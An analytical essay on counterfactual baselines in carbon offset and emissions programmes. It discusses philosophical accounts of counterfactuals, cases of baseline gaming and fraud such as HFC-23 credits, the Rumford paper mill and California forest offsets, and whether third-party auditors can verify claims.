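The disagreements described so far all concern missing data. Better maps, a variable for roads or a closer match would bring the estimates nearer to the truth, if there is one. But "without the project" can also refer to more than one alternative history, and more data cannot settle which one is meant.

Suppose the company holding the Congolese concession had not decided whether to log, and its decision would have depended on a loan, a minister and the price of timber. Without the project, the company might have logged the forest, or the concession might have lapsed. It is also unclear what else to assume absent. If only this project were absent, another developer might have protected the same forest and sold the credits, but that could not happen if there were no market for forest credits at all. A rule that refers only to "the absence of the project"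 does not specify which of these cases is the baseline.

One way to tell whether a dispute over a baseline comes from missing data or an incomplete rule is to imagine two careful analysts with a complete record of every clearing, contract and bank loan. If they would agree on the baseline, only data is missing. If they would still disagree because one removed the project from the comparison and the other removed the market, the rule still needs to specify which to remove.

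Robert Stalnaker, in "A Theory of Conditionals" (1968), proposed that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the possible world most like ours in which A happened. David Lewis, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), objected that there may be no single world most like ours. On his account, when several are tied, C has to hold in all of them.

Suppose two histories without the project are equally close to the real one, and loggers clear 2,000 hectares in one and 5,000 in the other. For Lewis, "they would have cleared 2,000" and "they would have cleared 5,000" are both false, though they might have cleared either amount. Stalnaker's theory requires one closest world, and in later work he treated each sentence as neither true nor false in such ties. Despite their disagreement, under both accounts an auditor could not certify 5,000 but could certify "at least 2,000", because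 that holds in both histories.

Closeness also depends on what the speaker holds fixed. Lewis discusses W. V. Quine's question of whether Caesar would have used the atom bomb or catapults if he had been in command in Korea. Either answer can be right, depending on whether we hold fixed the modern weapons or Caesar's knowledge. A regulator writing an offset rule faces the same choice about government policy, timber prices and rival conservation projects, and can settle it by specifying which of them to hold fixed.

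Larry Lohmann, of the British research group the Corner House, went further in *Carbon Trading* (2006), arguing that nobody can verify an offset baseline. There are many possible worlds without the project, he argued, and choosing one is a political decision that carbon accountants present as a technical forecast. He also objected that in these forecasts the developer is free to change the future, while villagers and officials follow a predictable course.

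Doctors learn whether drugs work even though nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient without the drug, and part of Lohmann's argument would wrongly rule that out. Lohmann's point about choice is harder to dismiss, especially where what happens to the forest depends on one decision, as with a concession. Where thousands of farmers each clear a little land, the prediction depends less on any one person's free choice, although a new road or a change of government would still affect them all.

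### What an average can settle

The usual reply to Lohmann is that evaluators might estimate the average effect of many forest projects even if they can't establish the baseline of any one. Similarly, an insurer can predict roughly how many houses will burn down this year, but not which ones.

The argument works to the extent that the errors are independent. The error in the estimate for project i is b + εᵢ, where b is common to all the projects and εᵢ is specific to project i. If the individual errors are typically 300 hectares a year, averaging over 36 projects reduces them to about 300/√36 = 50 hectares, but it does not change b. An error from a poorly matched savanna in Congo may cancel an opposite error in Peru, but a map that misses most clearings everywhere will also bias the average. Using several maps and methods therefore matters more than the number of projects.

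Because a few projects issued so many credits, the overall ratio of 10.7 that Swinfield and colleagues report has a wide 95% interval, from 5.4 to 26.5. Even at the lower end, more than four in five of the claimed hectares were not saved. A regulator could reject the old methods on this evidence without knowing the right baseline for any forest.

Evaluators could sometimes reject a single baseline too, because it takes much less evidence to show that a number is far too large than to find the correct one. Swinfield and colleagues could calculate a confidence interval for 42 projects. Only 12 had reductions clearly different from zero, so for most projects the evaluators could not be sure there was any benefit. Yet the claimed reduction was clearly too high at 32 of the 42.

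The holder of one credit cannot tell from an average whether that credit represents a tonne of avoided emissions. If a regulator divided every project's credits by 10.7, the total for these 44 projects would be about right, but the three that had claimed too little would lose most of the credits they had earned, and projects that had saved nothing would keep some. The correction would roughly work for a buyer with a share in all 44 projects, but not for a buyer with credits from just one. It would also be wrong for a new group of projects unless they resembled the old ones.

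Averaging also doesn't settle what "without the project" means. It can mean without that one project or without the whole credit market, and each meaning has its own average. Using matched forests as a comparison group means choosing the first, though usually nobody says so. Those forests show what happened where there was no project but the credit market still operated. That is probably the right comparison for someone deciding whether to pay for one more project. But a government deciding whether to allow forest credits at all needs to know what would happen without the market, which these studies don't show because none of their forests were outside it.

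## How participants profit from a baseline

Participants have some influence over the errors in their baselines. They decide whether to join, which site to enter and how to run it during measurement, and they usually know the site better than the regulator does. Random errors would partly cancel across a large programme, but errors that participants influence in this way may not.

Some participants commit fraud by faking a pattern of behaviour or hiding facts the regulator needs. Others optimise lawfully, choosing whichever permitted option pays best. Others merely accept an offer to be paid for what they already do, and this honest selection is harder to object to. All three can produce credits for reductions that did not happen, but fines deter only fraud.

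### Making more waste in order to destroy it

HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of HCFC-22, a refrigerant. In the Kyoto Protocol's accounting, a tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The CDM gave factories credits for destroying the gas instead of releasing it. The baseline was the gas a factory would have released, so it rose with the amount the factory made:

credits = tonnes of refrigerant × tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of refrigerant × 11,700

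The owner controls the output and, within limits, the waste rate. A factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year at a waste rate of 3% produces 300 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns 3.5 million credits. Halving the waste rate would halve the credits. Carbon Pulse's "HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests" puts the cost of destroying the gas at less than €1 per credit, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008. Even at €10 a credit, halving the waste rate would cost this owner about €16 million a year in lost profit. Michael Wara calculated in "Is the Global Carbon Market Working?" (2007) that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

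As safeguards, the CDM's method used each factory's past figures to cap the waste rate and the output that could earn credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories made significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it, and that the CDM's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much refrigerant they produced. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, described several factories whose output matched the creditable amount every year, although it had been lower or more variable before credits were available (EIA 2010). Ordinary demand for refrigerant is unlikely to explain this match. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the method.

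A later study from Resources for the Future, a US research institute, was more favourable to the programme. According to Carbon Pulse, it too found that some factories had raised production in 2001–2004, the years that set their baselines. But it also found factories that had received too few credits because the conservative method left some of their reductions uncounted, and the two errors may have cancelled out. That is a good reason not to dismiss all 540 million credits that these 19 projects received, about a third of the CDM's total. It doesn't show that the incentive was harmless, because owners who had raised production still profited.

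Russian factories provided a cleaner test after their projects dropped the safeguards. They earned credits through Joint Implementation (JI), the Kyoto programme for projects in industrialised countries. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined projects that destroyed HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another potent greenhouse gas. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large projects removed the safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* names the KCKK Polymer plant in the Kirov region among the sites where waste gas increased dramatically. Three projects are a small sample, but comparing each factory with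 its own past avoids most of the matching problems in the forest studies.

Schneider proposed replacing each factory's own waste rate with an ambitious benchmark. A factory that let its waste rate rise above the benchmark would then earn nothing for the extra gas. The CDM's Executive Board tightened its method in 2011, and the European Union, the main buyer, barred HFC-23 credits from its trading system starting in 2013. Governments later agreed, in the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, that ratifying countries must have their factories destroy the gas as far as practicable. Checking whether a factory has done so requires no baseline.

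### Five days at a paper mill

In demand response programmes, electricity grid operators pay large customers to use less power when supplies are tight. The payment depends on the gap between a customer's baseline, which represents its normal use, and its metered use. Two cases brought by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale power markets, show how cheaply a customer can raise its baseline.

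A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, used about 95 megawatts (MW) and generated nearly all of it on site. In 2007 it joined a programme run by ISO New England, the regional grid operator, which set each new member's baseline from the power it drew from the grid over five business days. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) records that the mill, following a plan by the consultant Richard Silkman, turned its generator down during those days and bought replacement power for about $120,000. Meter readings described in FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) show that the mill's purchases rose to 30–45 MW shortly before 7 a.m., when the programme's hours began, and fell back to 5–10 MW at 6 p.m., when they ended.

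The mill then ran its generator as usual. If its baseline were 40 MW and it ordinarily bought 10 MW, for example, the formula would show a 30 MW reduction in every programme hour, although the paper machines were using as much power as before. ISO New England paid $36,193 on the first day. The mill's share was 85%, so at that rate it recovered its $120,000 in four days.

ISO New England updated the baseline with each day's readings, which was supposed to keep it accurate. But it left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut back, since the customer should have used unusually little electricity that day. The mill offered to cut back on almost every working day at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. That was below the market price, so ISO New England nearly always accepted, and five days in July determined the baseline for more than six months. Electricity customers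 in New England paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened.

Silkman argued that no rule told customers how to run their generators during the baseline period. He also challenged anyone to define a normal baseline for a mill whose purchases from the grid varied so much. He was right that this was difficult, but FERC could reject the baseline he had arranged without finding the correct one. The mill had turned its generator down only during programme hours, at a loss, and the commission found no legitimate purpose for this.

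In January 2008, ISO New England told participants that several of them had learned to inflate their baselines. In February it raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121, so that some offers would fail and baselines would start to move again. The programme later closed. FERC fined Silkman $1.25 million and his company $7.5 million, according to the Portland Press Herald, but both settled for a total of about $1.5 million, payable over seven years, without admitting or denying a violation. The mill also neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to return its $2.8 million and pay a $10 million penalty, but it was bankrupt, and FERC accepted $3.0 million in total, only $200,000 more than the repayment.

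In the other case, the Maryland Stadium Authority's Baltimore stadiums took part in an emergency programme through a company called Enerwise. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, ran the programme. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) for Enerwise explains that one permitted baseline was the customer's electricity use in the two hours before an event. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise told them to "turn on everything" they could beforehand. On 24 September 2010, PJM declared an emergency that would begin two hours later, and witnesses saw the lights come on at the Orioles' baseball park, though the Orioles weren't playing that day. The false baseline at Rumford mostly cost money, but here the customer used extra power just as the grid was running short.

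PJM noticed, and neither Enerwise nor the authority received any payment for the inflated use in 2010. Enerwise had also promised reductions in 2009 that depended on two backup generators it knew might fail if they ran together. It paid a $780,000 penalty and returned $20,726 in profits from that promise, without admitting or denying manipulation. PJM meanwhile proposed a rule, described in a FERC order (2012), that would measure some customers' reductions from either the comparison load (estimated use without the event) or the customer's contribution to earlier peak demand, whichever was lower. A customer could still raise the comparison load by switching on the lights, but would gain nothing by raising it above the other figure.

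### Choosing the right forest

California lets companies in its emissions trading system use offset credits to cover up to 4% of their emissions for 2021–2025 and up to 6% for 2026–2030. Most of the credits come from forests whose owners promise to store more carbon than they otherwise would. The owner measures the carbon in the trees and models a baseline, which is how much the forest would hold, on average over 100 years, if the owner logged it without selling credits. The difference, after some deductions, determines how many credits the owner receives at the start. Because the baseline counts carbon stored rather than carbon emitted, a lower baseline gets the owner more credits.

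The California Air Resources Board (CARB) doesn't let the average carbon stock in an owner's modelled baseline fall below "common practice", which is the average for similar types of forest in the region. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) found that 89% of projects had baselines within 5% of that minimum. In most cases, therefore, the baseline depended mainly on how CARB had drawn the regions and grouped the forest types, and the owners' models of harvests and timber revenue made little difference.

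One region in the Southern Cascades combines wet coastal forest with much drier inland forest. The table shows what an average mixed-conifer forest in each part would earn against the single regional figure of 121.8 tonnes per acre.

| Part of the region | Average carbon (tonnes of CO₂ per acre) | Credits per acre before deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Wettest | 150.5 | 28.7 |
| Drier | 120.6 | 0 |
| Driest | 100.6 | 0 |

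The owner of 10,000 acres of ordinary wet forest could earn 287,000 credits, before deductions, without changing any plans. Badgley and colleagues found that projects clustered in the wet areas. In New Mexico, a project made up largely of Douglas fir and ponderosa pine enrolled as pinyon and juniper woodland, for which common practice was zero at the time. It received 4.4 million credits at the start, all of which the researchers consider excess. CARB later raised the common practice figure for that woodland to 8.74 tonnes per acre.

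To estimate the total error, they compared each forest with government survey plots containing a similar mix of species. Across 65 projects with 102 million credits, they found a net excess of 30 million credits, with a 90% interval from 20.5 to 38.6 million. The excess was worth about $410 million at market prices of the time. A few projects had received too few credits, including some on the northern California coast, where tanoak is common. Those forests may be recovering from the logging of larger species, and the researchers acknowledge that their method ignores such long-term changes.

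CARB's *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021) called a preliminary version of the study "a comparison against an alternative method" rather than an evaluation of the programme. CARB objected that the alternative averages rested on fewer plots, with unknown uncertainty, and that the study ignored the legal and financial limits on logging that owners must include in their models. The published paper answers the first objection, since its interval reflects the sampling error in the survey plots. The second objection is weaker because, in most projects, those limits did not keep baselines well above the floor. But CARB's general point about comparing methods is fair, because the 30 million figure depends on how the researchers matched species, and another defensible way of grouping forests would give a different total.

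ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations. We Respond* defends the organisation's description of the pattern as gaming and cherry-picking. The carbon data can't show that anyone intended it, because a developer who searched the map for wet forest would produce the same numbers as a family that had owned wet forest for a century, and neither would have broken a rule.

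CARB said in 2021 that it expected to update the method after completing its 2022 climate plan. The update had not appeared by 2025, when the legislature ordered a review of the offset methods. In a May letter, the California Forest Carbon Coalition (2026) cited a statutory deadline of January 2029 for updating them all. ICAP, an international forum for governments with carbon markets, reported that CARB planned a workshop on the subject for summer 2026.

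### Joining only when the baseline is too generous

A programme can issue false credits even if nobody manipulates a meter or searches a map. Suppose 100 sites each have a baseline of 100 tonnes, and without the programme half would emit 90 tonnes and half 110. The baseline is right on average, but the low emitters join, change nothing and earn 10 credits each, or 500 in total. The high emitters would have to cut 10 tonnes before earning their first credit, so they stay out.

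This is adverse selection. The average was correct for all 100 sites together but too high for the 50 that joined. If the regulator made participation compulsory and charged sites for emissions above the baseline, the high emitters would owe 500 credits, which would cancel those issued to the low emitters. Offset programmes are voluntary, so they issue credits to sites whose baseline is too high without collecting any from sites whose baseline is too low.

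Adverse selection can coexist with real reductions. Suppose credits sell for $10 each and every site can cut 15 tonnes at $5 a tonne. A low emitter that makes the cut spends $75 and sells 25 credits for $250. A high emitter would also spend $75, but it would end up at 95 tonnes and have only 5 credits to sell, for $50, so it stays out.

| What happens | Tonnes truly avoided | Net credits |
|---|---|---|
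| All sites must take part; none changes anything | 0 | 0 |
| Low emitters join and change nothing | 0 | 500 |
| Low emitters join and each cuts 15 tonnes | 750 | 1,250 |

The number of false credits is 500 whether or not the low emitters make an effort. If they do, an evaluator who visited their sites would find new equipment and real savings, and might easily miss the false credits.

Real sites don't fall into two neat groups. If the baseline's error varies across sites in a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ, and the sites with generous baselines join, their average surplus is

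σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

With a standard deviation of 10 tonnes, each participant gets about 8 credits without cutting emissions, even though the baseline is right on average. A regulator therefore has to predict emissions well at individual sites. The formula also assumes that the owners know what they would have emitted. If they can't predict their own emissions any better than the regulator can, they have much less information to use in deciding whether to join.

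The CDM's investment test was supposed to keep out projects that would have gone ahead anyway. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, a study of 1,350 Indian wind farms first circulated in 2021, Raphael Calel, Jonathan Colmer, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Matthieu Glachant checked how well the test worked. They looked for farms that had received credits but appeared to be better investments than other farms built without credits. If someone built a farm on a moderately windy site without credits, a similar farm on a windier site probably didn't need them either.

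By this method, at least 52% of the approved credits went to wind farms that developers would very likely have built anyway. The figure is meant as a minimum, because the comparison counts only the obvious cases. The comparison could still be wrong about particular farms if, for example, a developer without credits had a cheaper loan or built in the hope of getting credits later. The percentage also doesn't apply to project types such as landfill gas, where credits add more to the return.

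Studying real farms avoids relying on the developer's forecasts. The paperwork for these farms may have been accurate. In the voluntary market, Verra has since stopped accepting most new grid-connected wind and solar farms outside the least developed countries, and in 2024 the ICVCM refused its quality label to credits issued under the existing methods for renewable energy.

### Governments with allowances to spare

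JI seemed to protect automatically against false credits. Both the buyer's country and the host country had emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol, and the host had to give up one unit of its national allowance for every credit it issued. Suppose a host had an allowance of 100 million tonnes and emitted exactly that much. If it issued 5 million false credits, the buyers could emit 5 million tonnes more, but the host would have to cut 5 million tonnes at home or buy units from elsewhere.

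If the host emits only 60 million tonnes, it can give up 5 million units and still have 35 million to spare, so it has no reason to check whether the projects reduced emissions. Russia and Ukraine were in this position because their Kyoto targets used 1990 as the base year, and their emissions had fallen steeply when Soviet industry collapsed. In effect, their national baselines were inflated, and the two governments could turn part of the surplus into credits.

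They also approved most of the projects themselves. Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that national governments regulated 97% of JI projects, and that many were under way before their developers thought of applying for credits. One type of project in Ukraine earned credits for preventing fires in heaps of coal waste. Vladyslav Zhezherin, a Ukrainian consultant who worked on the evaluation, compared the business to printing money.

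That evaluation, *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015), concluded that about three-quarters of JI credits were unlikely to represent additional reductions. Of the six largest project types, only cutting nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants had high environmental integrity overall. Countries had issued 872 million JI credits by March 2015, and the evaluation estimated that the programme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

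The estimate compares JI with a world in which countries met their targets at home. Without JI, Russia and Ukraine could have sold their spare allowances directly, and some of the extra emissions would then have occurred anyway. But factories in the EU's trading system could use JI credits and not those allowances, so JI projects let the two countries sell their surplus in a much larger market.

Fining developers would not have solved this, because the government that should have punished them had approved their baselines and lost nothing by doing so. Carbon Pulse quotes a recommendation, first made to countries in 2011, to put all JI projects under international oversight. Governments didn't adopt it in time. JI effectively ended with Kyoto's first commitment period, which covered emissions up to 2012, and buyers had already used many of the credits.

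### Where lawful choice becomes fraud

US permit rules allow the owner of a cement kiln to pick the two dirtiest years of the past ten as a baseline. The Rumford mill's meter readings were accurate, but unlike the kiln owner, the mill created its readings to get the payment, then offered day after day to make reductions it did not intend to make. FERC therefore treated the readings as part of a fraud, even though they were accurate.

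To deter fraud, a regulator has to take more than the offender gained. If it catches half the offenders, it must recover at least twice the gain from each, and the $200,000 that the mill paid beyond repayment was far too little. Penalties don't work against a refrigerant factory that produces exactly up to its cap, or a landowner who enrols a wet forest. In those cases, the regulator has to change the formula and then check which choice is most profitable under the new one. When participants honestly choose whether to enrol, even a formula that is right on average fails. The regulator has to predict individual sites better, make participation compulsory or set the baseline low enough that few sites profit by doing nothing.

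A recent case shows how taking credit for what would have happened anyway can turn into fraud. American Efficient, a North Carolina company, sold energy savings to PJM and another grid operator in auctions meant to secure enough power for future years. It installed nothing, but paid shops and manufacturers for data on their sales of efficient appliances and claimed the savings as its own. In one example from FERC's April 2026 order, the company paid Home Depot 15 cents for data on the sale of a $10,619 refrigerator. In some years, about a third of the savings it sold in one market came from products that customers had bought before the company had any agreement with the seller.

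One executive had written in 2018 that "we do not need to provide additionality". FERC disagreed because the market rules required a project "designed to achieve" a reduction, which it took to mean a reduction that would not otherwise occur. It also found that American Efficient had misled PJM, including by not disclosing that it had been removed from two other markets. The commission imposed a $722 million penalty and ordered the company to return about $410 million. American Efficient denies wrongdoing (Camacho, 2026, *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*). If it doesn't pay the penalty within 60 days, the commission must go to a federal court (Troutman Energy Report, 2026, *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion*).

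Before the case was decided, PJM moved to exclude all energy efficiency sellers, including honest ones, from its auctions. JD Supra's *FERC Proposes Landmark Penalty for Alleged Energy Efficiency Resource Capacity Market Manipulation* notes that FERC approved the plan in November 2024, with the exclusion to apply after the 2025/26 delivery year.

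## What an auditor can and cannot check

Baseline claims combine records of what happened with judgements about what would have happened otherwise, and auditors are much better placed to check the records. An auditor who inspected the Rumford paper mill's meters, for example, would have found nothing wrong with them, because no meter records how much power a mill normally buys.

The hypothetical wind farm earned 80,000 credits a year because its developer expected a tariff of $60 per MWh. The developer's file might contain these statements.

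| Statement in the file | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|
| The farm generated 100,000 MWh | Meter readings and the grid company's invoices |
| The developer applied for credits before ordering the turbines | Dated applications and purchase orders |
| 100,000 × 0.8 = 80,000 | The auditor's own arithmetic |
| The developer followed the approved method | The text of the method |
| The tariff would be $60 | Contracts at other farms, official forecasts |
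| Investors would have refused a return of 7.8% | Returns on other projects |
| Nobody would have built the farm without credits | Nothing directly |

An auditor can sometimes use documents to refute a statement near the bottom of the table, but can rarely use them to confirm one. If the auditor finds a turbine order signed a year before the developer had heard of credits, the wind farm probably didn't need them. Finding no such order proves little, since the developer decides which papers go into the file. Similarly, a logging permit shows that a forest's owner could have cut the trees, but not that the owner would have.

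### Who hires the auditor

Offset programmes use auditors at two stages. At validation, before a programme accepts a project, the auditor reviews the design, the baseline and the case for additionality. At verification, after the project has been running for a while, the auditor checks the measured results and certifies the reductions. Validation therefore covers most of the judgements about what would have happened without the project.

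According to UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for a clean development mechanism* (2001), the same firm may not both validate a project and verify its emission reductions unless the CDM's Executive Board agrees. Auditors must show that they have no conflict of interest with the developer, even though the developer hires them. The voluntary market works in much the same way. Developers who use the certifier Gold Standard choose from a list of approved firms, according to Gold Standard's *Validation and Verification Bodies (VVBs)*.

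Under the CDM's rules, if the Board suspends an auditor and a review finds that the auditor's faulty report led to excess credits, the auditor must obtain and cancel the same number within 30 days. But an auditor is unlikely to face this penalty for accepting a far-fetched baseline that follows an approved method, because the rules count such a baseline as reasonable.

### The argument over paid auditors

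In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025), an editorial in *Science*, Cynthia Giles, a former senior adviser at EPA, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that auditors whom developers choose and pay cannot guarantee that credits are real. They said that an auditor who rejects most of a client's credits may not find another client. They added that people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of whoever they work for, usually without noticing, and that much of the evidence about offsets is ambiguous. Giles told Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit.

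Their evidence comes from 95 Verra-certified projects that earlier research or investigations had identified as seriously over-credited. They protected forests, distributed cookstoves or changed how farmers grew rice. The projects had gone through 305 audits, involving 21 of the 33 auditors then approved by Verra. The pair stress that the sample was never meant to represent all projects, in replies to critics that REDD-Monitor reprints in *Caveat emptor*. They wanted to know whether the failures came from a few bad firms, and concluded that the problem was wider.

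This is good evidence that removing one or two firms would not be enough, but much weaker evidence that the method of payment caused the failures. Most of the 33 firms would probably appear in 305 audits whatever the cause, and the study has no comparison group of projects whose auditors someone else had chosen.

Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that just four firms carried out most of the project validations in which problems came to light, and that the 95 projects are less than 4% of those Verra has registered. Both sides' figures can be true. We would need to know the four firms' share of all validations to tell whether they were unusually lax, since a firm that does half the work will make many of the mistakes. The 4% figure is also not an estimate of how often audits fail, because researchers have not examined most of the other projects closely.

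Verra also disputes the cause. It attributes the cookstove cases to alleged fraud by a developer's former chief executive, and says it suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects. It says the sources Giles and Coglianese cite on the forests do not blame the auditors, and that it has replaced the older methods. In Verra's view, an auditor's job is to determine whether a project followed the rules, and Verra's own staff then review every audit before issuing credits. The auditors' trade association similarly said that the programme is responsible for issuing credits.

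Verra is probably right about many of the forest projects. If the approved method lets a developer choose a reference region that is losing forest quickly, an honest auditor can confirm that the developer followed the method and still approve ten times too many credits. But this means an audit can be sound without showing that the reduction is real, while buyers who hear that an independent auditor has checked a credit are likely to think that someone has judged exactly that. Danny Cullenward, an economist and lawyer, told the climate news outlet Drilled that nobody asks auditors for that opinion, and that under a weak method their work is "effectively window dressing".

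Verra asks who else would pay for audits, since in most industries the party that wants a certificate buys the audit. Isometric, a smaller registry, chooses and pays the auditors itself, and its income comes from the buyers of credits. That removes the developer's influence over the auditor, although a buyer that wants cheap credits for its advertising may not want a strict audit either. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) recommends assigning auditors at random from a qualified pool and disclosing failed verifications, which would make it harder for a developer to quietly replace an auditor that refused to approve a project. Verra has called random assignment complicated and warned that an audit could cost twice as much if the auditor came from outside the region.

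### An experiment with factory auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat tested random assignment on industrial pollution. Since 1996, its most polluting factories had been required to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half the factories at random and changed the audits there in four ways:

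- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. It averaged 45,000 rupees, whereas the other factories reported paying about 24,000. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors under the old system had probably skipped some of the measurements.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
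- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated auditors' readings at factories under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

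Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within a pollution limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new system. This makes it unlikely that the trial had simply attracted more honest audit firms.

The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

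The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show whether random assignment would work alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that it would if the fee did not cover the cost of an audit. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that the pay had a separate effect, but the researchers did not assign that change at random. Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a body that funds such evaluations.

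Verra's warning about cost is plausible, since the fixed fee in this trial was nearly double the market price. But the market price was low partly because it covered so little measurement.

### Why a repeat check needs something to measure

Gujarat's system works because an engineer can put a probe into the same chimney a few days after the auditor does. The two readings may differ a little because pollution varies, but repeated large gaps in the factory's favour are evidence against the auditor. Offset programmes could use the same system to check much of what verification covers, such as whether households still use their new stoves or whether a wind farm's meter works.

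No one can measure what would have happened to a forest without its project. A second auditor can only provide another estimate, and paying auditors to agree with each other could make matters worse by leading them to report figures they don't believe. Suppose two auditors each privately believe that people would have cleared 2,000 hectares, but the usual method gives 5,000. If each expects the other to report 5,000, both will earn the bonus for agreeing by reporting 5,000.

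Assigning auditors randomly and paying them centrally would still help with such judgements, because an auditor with no client to please has less reason to choose the highest defensible number. But it would not narrow the range of defensible numbers. When West and colleagues applied Verra's four methods to a forest in Brazil, the highest baseline was 24 times the lowest. An honest, randomly assigned auditor could have approved either baseline if the developer had followed the rules for its chosen method.

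### When a regulator may challenge a forecast

In a long lawsuit in Michigan, the courts had to decide whether a regulator may challenge a judgement of this kind or must wait for measurements. In 2010, the utility DTE Energy spent $65 million overhauling a unit of its Monroe plant, the state's largest coal-fired power station. According to Justia's *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2017), DTE notified the state the day before work began that it expected emissions to rise by 100 times the amount that triggers a permit under New Source Review. The rules let an owner exclude an increase caused by growing demand for electricity if it is unrelated to the project, and DTE attributed the whole increase to such demand. It also described the work as routine maintenance, which is exempt. It didn't get a permit or install the modern pollution controls that a permit would have required.

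The government sued that year. The trial court ruled that EPA could not act until measurements taken after the project showed that the forecast was wrong, as Winston & Strawn's *Appellate Court Rules for EPA in Groundbreaking New Source Review Case* (2013) explains. In March 2013, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed. Congress had required permits before construction, and EPA could not enforce that requirement in time if it had to wait for the pollution.

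EPA won only a limited right to review DTE's forecast. It could check whether the company had made the forecast as the regulations required, but it could not "second-guess" the substance, according to Schoonover's summary of the ruling in *United States v. DTE Energy Co* (2015). In effect, the court let EPA check the method and the arithmetic but not the judgement about demand, which accounted for the entire increase. The trial court ruled for DTE again in 2014. By then, measured emissions had stayed within the company's forecast, according to *Industry Notches Another New Source Review Victory* (2014) by Hunton, a law firm that represents industry.

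The measurements are weaker evidence for DTE than they seem. Emissions can stay low because a project did not raise them, but also because demand fell or because the owner ran the plant less while the government was suing the company. An auditor would need another counterfactual to choose between these explanations.

In January 2017, the Sixth Circuit reversed the trial court a second time, but its three judges could not agree on why. Judge Martha Craig Daughtrey thought EPA could challenge DTE's claim about demand. Judge Alice Batchelder, who had dissented in 2013, agreed only with the result, because she considered the court bound by its earlier ruling. Judge John Rogers, who had written that ruling, dissented. Jaffe (2017), in *The NSR Regulations Still Make No Sense*, complained that the outcome rested on one judge's opinion.

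The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2017. By then EPA, under its new administrator, Scott Pruitt, had adopted DTE's losing arguments, according to Earthjustice's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines Review of DTE Energy Air Pollution Case*. (Earthjustice represented the Sierra Club, which had joined the suit against DTE.) In a memorandum that month, Pruitt wrote that the agency did not intend to second-guess forecasts by owners who had followed the procedure, and that it would focus on whether emissions actually rose. Under that policy, an owner with a doubtful forecast has a strong reason to hold emissions down while EPA is watching, and much less reason afterwards. DTE settled with the government in 2020, so no court decided how much of the predicted increase was due to demand.

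### Two auditors and one file

A person drafting or checking a baseline rule can ask whether two independent auditors, given the same file, could reach the same number, and whether either could show that the firm's number is wrong.

| Baseline | Would two auditors reach the same number? | Could one show the firm to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A cement kiln's average emissions over two chosen years | Yes, from its records | Yes, from the records and past legal limits |
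| A wind farm's expected tariff | Only if a contract or law fixes it | Only if it is far from comparable prices |
| A forest's losses without its project, by any approved method | No | Sometimes, years later, if the claim is far too high |
| The increase DTE attributed to demand | Probably not | Partly, if the old unit could not have run harder |
| California's regional average for forest carbon | Yes, by looking it up | Only if the owner used the wrong figure |

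"The same number" has to mean close enough that the difference would not matter. If two auditors estimate the kiln's increase at 20 and 30 tons, they agree for practical purposes because both figures are below the 40-ton threshold. If they estimate it at 35 and 45 tons, they disagree about whether the owner needs a permit, even though the difference is still ten tons.

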